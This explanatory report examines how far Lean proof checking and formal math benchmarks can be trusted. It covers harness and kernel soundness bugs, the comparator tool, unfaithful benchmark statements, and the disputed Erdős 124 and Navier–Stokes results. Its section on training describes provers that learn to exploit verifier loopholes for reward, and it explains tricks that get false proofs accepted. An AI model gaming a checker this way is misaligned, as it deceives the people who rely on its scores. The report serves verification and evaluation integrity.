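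*Prover Agent* (2025) reports that DeepSeek corrected the results in a second version of its paper. It also mentions a separate bug in a program that harnesses use to send code to Lean. A PutnamBench leaderboard in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 47 solved problems for DeepSeek's system, down from 62, but it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the bug.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. The harness had treated the absence of an error message as evidence of a proof. A stricter harness would have caught the bug earlier by requesting the theorem's axioms, which Lean can't list for a theorem it never recorded.

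### Checking that it is the right theorem

Soon after that bug was found, Rute (2025) posted a much simpler trick on the Lean forum. A file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since one times zero is zero. The file also passed lean4checker and the axiom check, and when Rute printed the theorem, Lean still displayed 1 + 0 = 0. The official checks at the time confirmed that the file proved a theorem without testing whether the theorem meant what a reader would take it to mean.

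The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote a tool called comparator to close this gap. The FRO built it to support the AIMO competitions, with feedback from the AIMO team, so that Kaggle could score Lean proofs reliably, according to *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir. However, AIMO's contests have not relied on Lean for scoring so far.

The organiser writes a challenge file that contains the official statement, and the entrant supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then

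1. compiles each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the entrant's code can alter;
2. exports the theorems, definitions and proofs to a plain format that contains no running code;
3. checks that every definition used in the official statement is identical in both files, which would expose a redefined plus sign;
4. checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms;
5. replays the entrant's proof through Lean's kernel and, if the organiser wishes, through nanoda, a separately written checker in another programming language.

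The organiser still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system, comparator's own code and the soundness of Lean's logic, and to assume that no bug affects all the checkers in use. The challenge file must also be right, which comparator can't test. Comparator's documentation warns that many problems where the entrant has to fill in a definition as well as a proof "can be gamed", and it calls for an additional reviewer, as Myers did for "determine" problems.

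Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but write that it doesn't address the `apply?` bug. This seems inconsistent with the steps above. A theorem that never reached the kernel would be missing from the exported solution, so comparator would have nothing to match against the challenge and should reject the entry.

Comparator took a while to catch on. In December 2025, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called it a beta version at best and asked whether PutnamBench's maintainer was using it. Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a benchmark built around it, in which solvers write their proofs in separate files and leave the challenge files unchanged. Other tools do part of what Comparator does. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a program that compares a compiled submission with the target statement, but users must provide their own sandbox. AXLE's *verify proof* is a faster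 check, but according to its documentation, a creative adversary can get an invalid proof past it. The documentation recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

Lean's manual calls comparator with external checkers the "gold standard" and reserves it for high-risk cases such as "proof marketplaces, high-reward proof competitions, unaligned AI". A prize for proving an AI system safe could involve all three.

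### Bugs in the kernel itself

The kernel is small, but in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make it accept false theorems. The most public case concerned the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no placeholders. The disproof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled data types defined inside other data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

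The false proof passed even when checked through comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledged when it released the fix. Nanoda didn't share the bug but had a different one, which its developer had only just fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. This weakens the case for using two checkers. Two separately written programs will rarely both miss the same honest mistake, but an attacker can find one bug in each and combine them, so a second checker may only double the attacker's work.

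Lean's release notes from 22 July to 14 September describe eight soundness bugs, counting this one.

| Fixed in 2026 | Location of the flaw | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Undeclared variables inside certain definitions | Comparator |
| 28 July | Data types nested inside other data types | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 10 August | Two bugs, in the module system and in the kernel's internal names | Comparator |
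| 10 August | Expressions for the levels of types | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Stored results of earlier equality checks | Nanoda |
| 14 September | The test for whether a term is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
| 14 September | A counter in Lean's memory management | Any checker that doesn't run on Lean's own runtime |

AI systems helped to find at least five of the eight bugs. Lean (2026) credits the first to Patrick Hulin, who worked with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The August notes in Lean (2026) mark which bugs could get past comparator when it used only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam, who was once responsible for the IMO Grand Challenge and now works at OpenAI, found all three September bugs using the company's internal models. Lean (2026) says that these three required deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. They are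 therefore a concern for contest organisers, though mathematicians who check their own work have little reason to worry.

Nanoda accepted one of the September false proofs. Lean4lean probably would have rejected that proof, but the memory bug may have affected Lean4lean too, because it is written in Lean. An organiser who ran both checkers would probably have caught all three false proofs, which supports using several checkers more strongly than the Collatz case does.

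The trusted code base also includes software below the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue tick marks beside it. The security firm had found a flaw in a low-level function for cutting up text, and the flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The firm stressed that the kernel's logic was not at fault. In September, Lean's developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could cause Lean to produce wrong results in rare cases.

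Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). The usual remedy is to write more checkers and compare them. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, described the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. It ran 20 to 50 percent slower, could check all of Mathlib, and allowed Carneiro to prove parts of the kernel correct. However, he derived it from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of the same bugs (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "lean4lean"*). Slides by Lean (2026) list two more checkers, written in Rust, and invite anyone to submit another. The Lean Kernel Arena tests all of them on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

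Eight soundness bugs in under two months is cause for concern, and there may be more. When a checker accepts a proof of `False`, that proves the checker has a fault. Developers can then fix the code and run the corrected version over every stored proof to see whether any result depended on the bug. The kernel is also a program of limited size that anyone can read, which limits the amount of code to search for bugs. A safety challenge could use the same kernel and the same repair process unchanged, because the kernel applies the same rules to a theorem about a robot as to one about triangles. This looks like the easiest part of mathematics contests to transfer.

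### Training on the score

The risk is greater when developers use the checker's verdict as a reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence, mainly the three DeepSeek proofs, is too limited to support "any", but the spurious answers that Liu and colleagues had to remove by hand lend the warning some support. In the forum thread that Jiang (2025) began with *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, Myers similarly wrote that AIs can discover bugs in the verification process while training.

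A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the checker without intending to. If one attempt in a million happens to hit such a flaw, training reinforces that attempt just as it would a real proof. The 2026 bugs make such accidents easier to imagine, since current models can evidently find weaknesses in the kernel when someone asks them to.

The need for speed makes the problem worse. Training produces so many attempts to check that developers have a reason to use a fast, permissive checker during training and save comparator for the final score. The model is then trained mostly against the weaker checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checking in the reward itself. This takes more computing time, but it is hard to make up for later, because a model that has learned to exploit a flaw will need retraining, even though an organiser can rescore old submissions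 in an afternoon.

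## How often does a formal statement differ from the problem it stands for?

A formal benchmark is a fixed set of problems, each translated into a formal statement, and a prover's score is the share of statements it proves. Even with a flawless checker, that score is only as trustworthy as the translations. Several of these benchmarks are years old, and outsiders have had time to compare the Lean statements with the original problems. They found many mismatches, even though the translators always had a written original to work from.

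### Four benchmarks and their scores

miniF2F contains 488 problems from textbooks and school contests, including some from the IMO. Half are for testing and half for validation, which means tuning a system before the test. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, ran five provers on the test half. The best of them, Goedel-V2, proved 82.0 percent of the statements with 32 attempts at each. Provers have improved since, so the current record is probably higher.

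ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. LongCat-Flash-Prover ranks first on its test portion with 47.3 percent, again with 32 attempts, according to Wizwand's *theorem proving*, another of the site's machine-compiled tables. This figure needs confirmation from a better source. FormalMATH is much larger, with 5,560 problems ranging from olympiads to undergraduate courses, and its makers also offer a selection of 425.

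PutnamBench is a set of university contest problems translated by hand, with 672 in the Lean version. According to the project's page, about 60 percent of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and researchers can choose whether to give the prover that answer. In July 2024 George Tsoukalas, one of the benchmark's creators, told members of the Lean forum that all the methods his team had tried solved just one of the 640 Lean problems it then contained.

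Two years later, the benchmark may be fully solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reported solving 668 of 672 problems in January, when the next-best system had solved 581. In August, Logical Intelligence reported solving all 672. Aleph, the company's prover, uses language models to break a theorem into smaller ones, and it called Lean about 2,500 times per problem on average. The average cost was $74 per problem, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469.

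Both scores come from the company. It says that it sent its proofs to the benchmark's authors for verification and that the results then appeared on the public leaderboard. Wizwand also lists 668, but it may only have copied the number. The company doesn't specify in its reports whether Aleph had to find the answers itself.

Some of the original statements were false, so Aleph couldn't have reached 672 with them. By August it had proposed corrections to 28 of the original statements, about 4 percent. The company's staff checked each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all.

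### From words to proof

Ospanov and colleagues tested AI models on miniF2F as if it were a math olympiad. One model translated each problem from words into Lean, a second tried to prove the translation, and people compared the proved theorem with the original problem. A proof of an oversimplified version received no credit, because most olympiad graders would give it little or none.

Earlier papers had credited the best translator with 97 percent accuracy on miniF2F and the best prover with 69 percent. If success at one task were independent of success at the other, the two together would solve about 67 percent of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues put the best result at about 36 percent, though in their full results the strongest pair, the Kimina translator and the Goedel-V2 prover, solved 49.2 percent of the test half. The same pair scored 77.5 percent when every proved translation counted,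 even if it simplified the problem, so comparing the theorems with the original problems lowered its score by more than a third.

Translation errors caused part of this loss. The 97 percent figure was for a translator called Herald, and it came from an automated judge. One language model turned each Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original. When Ospanov's team repeated this procedure on the test half, the judge accepted 97.5 percent of Herald's translations, while Lean experts accepted 62.7 percent. The judge accepted 98.4 percent of Kimina's translations, and the experts accepted 90.6 percent. On a version of miniF2F that restored the original contest wording, the judge still accepted 98.4 percent of Kimina's translations, but the experts accepted only 75.4 percent.

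The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Each translator made 128 attempts per problem, and the experts read only the first one that Lean could compile, while the judge seems to have had all 128 to choose from. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts, accepting 49.6 percent of Herald's translations against their 55.3 percent.

Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to hallucinate. Even a low, constant error rate could produce the same effect. If a judge wrongly accepts 3 percent of unfaithful translations and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 98 percent chance of accepting at least one of 128 unfaithful translations of a problem. A safety challenge that let entrants keep resubmitting specifications to an automated judge would have the same problem.

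miniF2F itself caused the rest of the loss. Provers had earned their high scores on Lean statements that were often easier than the problems, so they did worse when a translator gave them the real thing. Problem 6 of IMO 1981, for example, defines a function of two variables and asks for its value at (4, 1981). The formal version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe asks only for a rule connecting consecutive values, which leaves the value itself uncomputed.

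Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of miniF2F's problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original Lean statements were impossible to prove. The team published two corrected versions. The simplified version keeps many of the easier formal statements and rewrites the informal ones to match. The competition version restores the original contestants' task, including choosing among multiple-choice options.

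The Kimina and Goedel-V2 pair rose from 49.2 percent to 69.7 percent with the simplified version of the benchmark, and to 61.5 percent with the competition version. The models were the same throughout, so the whole gain came from changes to the benchmark. Some of it arose because easier problems became the official ones, so a system no longer lost points for solving them.

### Why the audits give such different numbers

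Ammanamanchi and colleagues used software to search for faults instead of reading every problem. They ran it on 13 versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. It produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings that an expression might not mean what its author intended. For 398 of the findings, it also produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample. About half of these appear to be ProverBench's axioms and placeholders, which don't make a statement unfaithful.

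*Ground False*, a 2026 audit, examined one benchmark, ProofNet, in more detail. It combined attempts to prove or refute each statement in Lean with a language model's assessment and human review. Of 367 formal statements in ProofNet, 104 were false. Another 100 weren't false but didn't match the exercise, so 204 (56 percent) were unfaithful. The same procedure gave rates of unfaithful statements between 4.8 and 60.0 percent on six other benchmarks.

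| Benchmark | Statements examined | What the auditors counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Lean statements they corrected | over 300 |
| miniF2F | 488 | Statements that nobody could prove | 16 |
| Five benchmarks in 13 versions | 10,318, with repeats | Automatic findings of any kind | 4,833 |
| Five benchmarks in 13 versions | 10,318, with repeats | Findings with mechanical evidence | 398 |
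| ProofNet | 367 | Unfaithful statements | 204 |
| ProofNet | 367 | False statements | 104 |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Statements corrected during proof attempts | 28 |

The 10,318 statements include seven versions of miniF2F, two of which contain the same Lean text, so one old error can appear several times. One statement can also trigger several warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore warn against reading their totals as error rates, and ranking the benchmarks by percentages computed from those totals would be a mistake.

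The audit method matters even more. The software of Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified only five faults in the original ProofNet, where *Ground False* found 104 false statements. The two audits may have used different editions, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The software certifies only faults it can prove without help, and most of ProofNet's faults evidently take more mathematics to prove than it can do alone.

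Auditors also apply different standards. Ospanov and colleagues treated a Lean statement as simplified if it gave away an answer that contestants had to find, but PutnamBench offers such statements as a legitimate option. *Ground False* calls judgements of faithfulness "inherently subjective". That is a little strong for the many cases where a counterexample exists, but fair for the rest.

The range from 4.8 to 60.0 percent is more informative, because one team applied the same procedure to all six benchmarks. *Ground False* attributes most of the variation to how carefully people had prepared each set. This is encouraging, since it means careful preparation can bring the rate down to about one statement in twenty. That may be tolerable for a benchmark with hundreds of problems, where a few errors hardly change the total, but much less so for a safety prize that depends on a single theorem.

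### Statements that ask for too little or too much

The easiest way to weaken a theorem is to leave out part of its conclusion. Problem 6 of IMO 1983 asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to determine when equality holds. Some versions of miniF2F include only the inequality.

Omitting a condition can also weaken a theorem if the condition restricts what the prover has to find. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication) with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup, a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup, for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version omitted the requirement that *p* be a prime divisor of 312. A prover could choose *p* = 1 and offer the subgroup containing only the identity element, which every group has.

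Leaving out an assumption can make a formal statement false, because the theorem must then hold in more cases. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and contestants must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in CombiBench didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false.

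A formal statement that omits an assumption can still be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a ProofNet linear algebra exercise because it doesn't require the vector space *V* to have finite dimension, which they say the result depends on. They seem to be wrong. The proof needs only that every subspace of *V* has a complement, and this also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which follows from Lean's standard axioms. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise, and auditors would disagree about whether it is faithful. The example also shows that experts looking for errors can misjudge a short statement.

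Lean can introduce an error without warning. In a forum discussion of ProverBench with Rute and others, Niels Voss examined a problem asking for a proof that 4*kxy* − 1 never divides *x*ᵐ + *y*ⁿ when all the variables are positive whole numbers. The Lean version was supposed to call the sum *z*, but it introduced that name inside one assumption and then used it outside. Lean treated the second *z* as a new variable and added it to the theorem. When every other variable is 1, the real sum is 2 and 4*kxy* − 1 is 3, but the new *z* can be 3, which is divisible by 3. Thomas Zhu replied that everyone who has a language model write formal statements should turn off the feature that adds undeclared variables. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the same.

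Sometimes the error is in the original problem. One ProverBench problem gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of an equation but swaps two of the variables. A translator can copy the mistake into Lean or correct it, and a check of the Lean against the original wording would rate the copied mistake as the better translation.

### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, but subtraction must still return a natural number for every pair of inputs. Lean's library therefore defines the result as 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Similarly, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. These conventions are consistent and convenient for people who know them, but they can mislead anyone who copies a formula from a textbook.

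In one example from FormalMATH, *M* is the set of all numbers of the form *a*² + 1, and *N* is the set of all numbers of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The correct answer is that *N* contains everything in *M* and also the number 1.

The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. When *b* is 2, the formula should give 4 − 8 + 5 = 1. Lean first calculates 4 − 8, gets 0, and then adds 5, so the result is 5. The same thing happens whenever *b* is less than 4.

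| *b* | Correct value of *b*² − 4*b* + 5 | Value in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The correct set *N* begins 1, 2, 5, 10, while Lean's version begins 5, 10, 17. *M* begins 2, 5, 10, 17 in both cases. So in Lean, *N* lies inside *M*, the reverse of what the problem claims, and the formal statement is false. Declaring the numbers as integers would fix it. The formula looks the same in Lean as in the original, so a mathematician who doesn't know how Lean subtracts can easily miss the error.

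### Assumptions that can never all hold

A statement is *vacuous* if it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. The following theorem assumes that a whole number is both negative and positive, and concludes that it is 17:

```lean
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : 0 < x) : x = 17 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction between the two assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof and would also accept it with 18 or any other number.

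Real cases are harder to spot. CombiBench includes a problem from the 2011 IMO shortlist about an infinite string of the letters *a* and *b* that repeats itself every *N* letters, where *N* is the smallest such number. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by assuming that the string does not repeat with any period less than *N*, which in Lean includes 0. Shifting a string by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every string and the assumption is contradictory.

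Ammanamanchi and colleagues show an AI model's proof that uses this contradiction in a few lines and does no combinatorics. Considering only periods greater than 0 fixes the problem, and CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement. A safety theorem could have the same fault. If its assumptions about a system's surroundings contradict each other, one can prove that any system is safe.

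### Free points and impossible problems

A formal statement that is too weak or vacuous raises scores, because a prover gets full credit for less work. Ospanov and colleagues identified 45 test problems that miniF2F had oversimplified. Goedel-Prover-SFT, an older model, proved 33 of the simplified statements but only 13 of the corrected ones. A Kimina prover also proved 33 of the simplified statements, but it proved 24 of the corrected ones. The flawed statements had made two quite different provers look equally good, which is arguably worse for a contest than raising every score by the same amount.

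False statements lower scores because they have no valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 20 problems from four datasets, all with mechanically proven faults that made them impossible to prove. They corrected the statements by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The zeros were inevitable, so the experiment mainly shows that these rather small models could solve some of the corrected problems. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how much a typical score would change.

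miniF2F gives a similar picture. Once Ospanov and colleagues had repaired the 13 unprovable statements in its test half, Goedel-V2 proved eight. But its overall score on the test half still fell from 82.0 to 74.2 percent with the simplified version, because the corrections also took away many easy points.

False statements also limit the score a prover can honestly reach. If 28 percent of the statements in ProofNet are false, that limit is 72 percent, and a score of 47 percent would be about two-thirds of what is possible. Too many weak statements could hide this limit, because they raise the score and partly offset the effect of the false ones.

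Researchers also use benchmarks to grade AI models that translate problems into formal statements, often by testing whether a model's statement is equivalent to the official one. If the official statement is wrong, a faithful translation fails the test and a model that makes the same mistake passes. In a 2024 forum discussion with Rute, Auguste Poiroux, who later worked on a corrected ProofNet, worried that results might therefore favour models whose mistakes resemble human ones. *Ground False* reports that bad reference statements make translators look more alike than they are.

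### Ways to find the errors

Searching for a counterexample is the most conclusive test, because a single counterexample proves the formal statement false, whatever its author meant. The software of Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a case that satisfies the assumptions but violates the conclusion. It found 79 counterexamples across the 13 versions. But the search can't try every real number or every infinite group, and it can't detect a weak statement, because a weak statement is usually true.

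A test for vacuity tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. It works well when the contradiction is simple arithmetic, such as a number that must be both negative and positive, but it misses contradictions that take real mathematics to derive. Failing to find a contradiction is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions can hold together. An example that satisfies all of them would be much better evidence, and a benchmark could require one for each statement.

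Other checks flag risky expressions, such as a subtraction of natural numbers when the software can't prove that the result won't be negative. These checks produced 796 warnings about subtraction and 1,518 about division by zero. Many are harmless because the necessary condition appears somewhere the software doesn't check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore asked language models to sort 55 of these warnings from ProverBench, 42 of which were genuine. The best model was right about 83 percent of the time, while calling every warning genuine would have been right 76 percent of the time.

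Language models can also compare the Lean statement with the original wording, which no simple program can do. To test this, Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected 92 problems and asked each model whether each problem contained each of six kinds of error, for a total of 552 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87 percent of the errors (its recall), but only 30 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). GPT-5.2 had a recall of 91 percent and a precision of 24 percent. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 raised more than 300 alarms, of which fewer than 80 were correct.

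The scoring was somewhat harsh, because it counted a false alarm when a model noticed a real error but put it in the wrong category. Newer models may also do better. Still, the models were fairly good at noticing a wrong definition or a missing condition, but poor at noticing when a Lean statement had all the right pieces and combined them wrongly, which is where help is most needed.

ProofNetVerif, a collection from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) that can be used to test automated judges, contains 3,752 AI translations that people labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Only 1,142 of them, about 30 percent, are faithful.

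Trying to prove the statements exposes errors that inspection misses. Logical Intelligence writes that Aleph produced counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements while working on the proofs. Tsoukalas and his colleagues had cross-checked their translations before release, though Tsoukalas had warned the forum that some mistakes probably remained. Aleph could read both the Lean and the English, so it could propose a correction when they didn't match.

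However, this method finds false statements more readily than weak ones. Entrants have a good reason to investigate and report a false statement, because it loses them a point. They gain a point by proving a weak statement, and people rarely reread the question after a successful proof. Harmonic's Aristotle, for example, proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the weakness only because the proof was so easy. In a safety challenge, entrants would probably report a specification that their system can't meet long before they reported one that is too lenient.

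The remaining method is human review, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the gold standard. It is the only method here that can in principle catch every kind of error, but ProofNet's record suggests that one round isn't enough. A second reader who didn't write the statement would help, as would requiring an explanation in words of what each assumption does. Both take time from people who know Lean and the relevant mathematics.

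Newer benchmarks do more of this work before publication. Anyone can submit problems to lean-eval, the benchmark built around comparator, but its maintainers promise to review them carefully before adding them. They prefer problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions and about a page of additional setup, which leaves less new text in which to make a mistake. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company Vals AI worked with Lean experts on ProofBench, whose leaderboard uses 100 private problems with vetted formal statements. Keeping the problems private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders, who found most of the errors described above, from auditing them.

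### Errors in an answer key

Number-matching avoids the translation into Lean, but people still have to write a clear question and a correct answer, which is hard. In June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI published an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems. That figure is about as bad as the worse results for formal benchmarks, but the percentages don't show which method is more reliable, because a flaw in a problem or its answer isn't the same as an unfaithful translation.

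Errors in answer keys and errors in formal statements affect scores differently. A wrong number in the key mostly lowers scores, because a system that solves the problem correctly loses a point and only a system that makes the matching mistake gains one. The error becomes noticeable when several strong systems agree on an answer that differs from the key. A formal statement that is too weak gives a point to every prover that can prove the easier version, and since those proofs are valid, checking them doesn't reveal the error.

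## Does a checked proof settle a problem that was set in words?

Auditors of a formal benchmark take the written problem as the standard and check the Lean version against it. That works for old contest problems because everyone agrees on what they mean. An open research problem may be less settled, because its author may have stated it in two different ways or the official wording may allow an easier problem than the one most mathematicians care about. Both happened between November 2025 and September 2026, with problems for which AI systems had produced proofs that Lean accepted.

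### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated a problem unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

Problem 124 is about adding up powers. Choose a few whole numbers as bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. You may use each power of each base at most once, and you want to know which numbers you can make. For example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7. If the bases are *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ, the question is whether you can make every sufficiently large number whenever

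1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7 the left side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The two versions differ in which small powers they allow. In the easier version, which appeared under Erdős's name alone in two problem collections in 1997, the number 1 counts as a power of every base, so three bases give you three 1s. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed the harder version in a 1996 paper. It allows only the powers *d*ᵏ and above of each base *d*, where *k* is a fixed whole number of at least 1. With *k* = 1, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give you no 1s, and you can no longer make 5. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, you could never make an odd number.

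The easier version has a short proof. We list the powers of all the bases in increasing order and add them to a pile one at a time. Suppose the powers in the pile add up to *T*, and we can make every number from 0 to *T* by adding some of them together. If the next power *x* is at most *T* + 1, then including it lets us make every number from 0 to *T* + *x*.

The condition on the bases guarantees that *x* is never too big. For each base *d*, let *d*ᵉ be its smallest power not yet in the pile. The powers of *d* already there add up to (*d*ᵉ − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since *x* is the smallest power left from any base, *d*ᵉ is at least *x*, so these powers add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). By the condition, the total over all the bases is at least *x* − 1, as the argument requires. The pile begins with a 1, so you can make every whole number. In the harder version the process can't start, because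 the smallest power is at least 3 and you can't make 1 or 2.

Harmonic's system Aristotle proved the easier version in Lean in November 2025. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, a Harmonic mathematician, wrote that he believed the Lean statement was "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of)" the conjecture on Bloom's site. He seems to have been right about the conjecture as the site stated it.

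Nguyễn (2025) brought news of the proof to the Lean forum in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Before anyone got excited, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was correct and that nobody had already published a solution. He also remarked on how short the proof was. Within a few hours, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one place, but pointed out that the original paper posed the harder problem, about which the proof appeared to establish nothing.

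Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. He called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper never mentions the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it, and Erdős could have meant what he wrote. A slip still seems likelier, given how easy the 1997 version is, but Erdős is no longer alive to confirm it.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the company's Formal Conjectures collection, now lists the two versions as separate theorems. It credits Alexeev, using Aristotle, with solving the easier one and names no solver for the harder one. In Lean, both theorems use the same definition of the permitted sums. The easier version sets the parameter *k* to 0, while the harder one allows any nonzero *k* and adds the condition about common factors.

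This error would have passed the checks that work for benchmarks. Alexeev compared the Lean statement with the wording on the website, and the two matched. To notice the error, someone had to know that an earlier paper contained a different version of the problem. Joseph Myers commented in the same thread that open problems don't divide neatly into solved and unsolved, because a problem as literally stated can be much easier than the one intended, and people can then reformulate it to rule out the easy argument.

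### Four statements for one prize

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without bound within a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations would stop describing it at a singularity. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million each. The institute presented the problems in Paris in 2000, according to its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

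Clay's official problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Region | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force is allowed | For some smooth starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth |
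| D | A box that repeats in every direction | A smooth force is allowed | For some smooth starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth |

Statements A and C could both be true, so C is not the opposite of A. A holds if every starting flow stays smooth when no force acts, while C needs only one starting flow and one smooth force that together lead to a breakdown. A breakdown that depends on a force would therefore prove C and leave A open. A breakdown without any force would prove C and also refute A, because a force of zero is smooth.

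On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite. A fluid at rest with no force on it never moves, so this construction needs the force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which sets out criteria for an unforced singularity, therefore takes statement B as its target after the announcement.

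*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the versions without a force. Allowing a force gives anyone looking for a singularity a lot of freedom, because they can write down almost any motion of the fluid and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. The forced problem is therefore to find a motion that becomes infinitely fast while the calculated force stays smooth. The unforced problem is far stricter, because the calculated force has to be zero everywhere.

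OpenAI's defence is that nobody put in an infinite force by hand. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become huge near the singularity, and they have to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth remainder, which is mathematically difficult. The official wording also supports OpenAI on a narrower point. Statements C and D explicitly mention the force and require it to be smooth, so its inclusion is hard to dismiss as a slip of the kind Erdős may have made. But the wording doesn't settle whether the forced question deserved the same standing as the unforced one.

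OpenAI gave the four statements to separate groups of AI agents, some trying A and B and others C and D. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. An organiser who accepts any of several statements can expect well-funded entrants to try them all and prove the easiest.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI's model had benefited from their sessions with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI replied that nobody there had seen their unpublished work, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data had helped improve its models.

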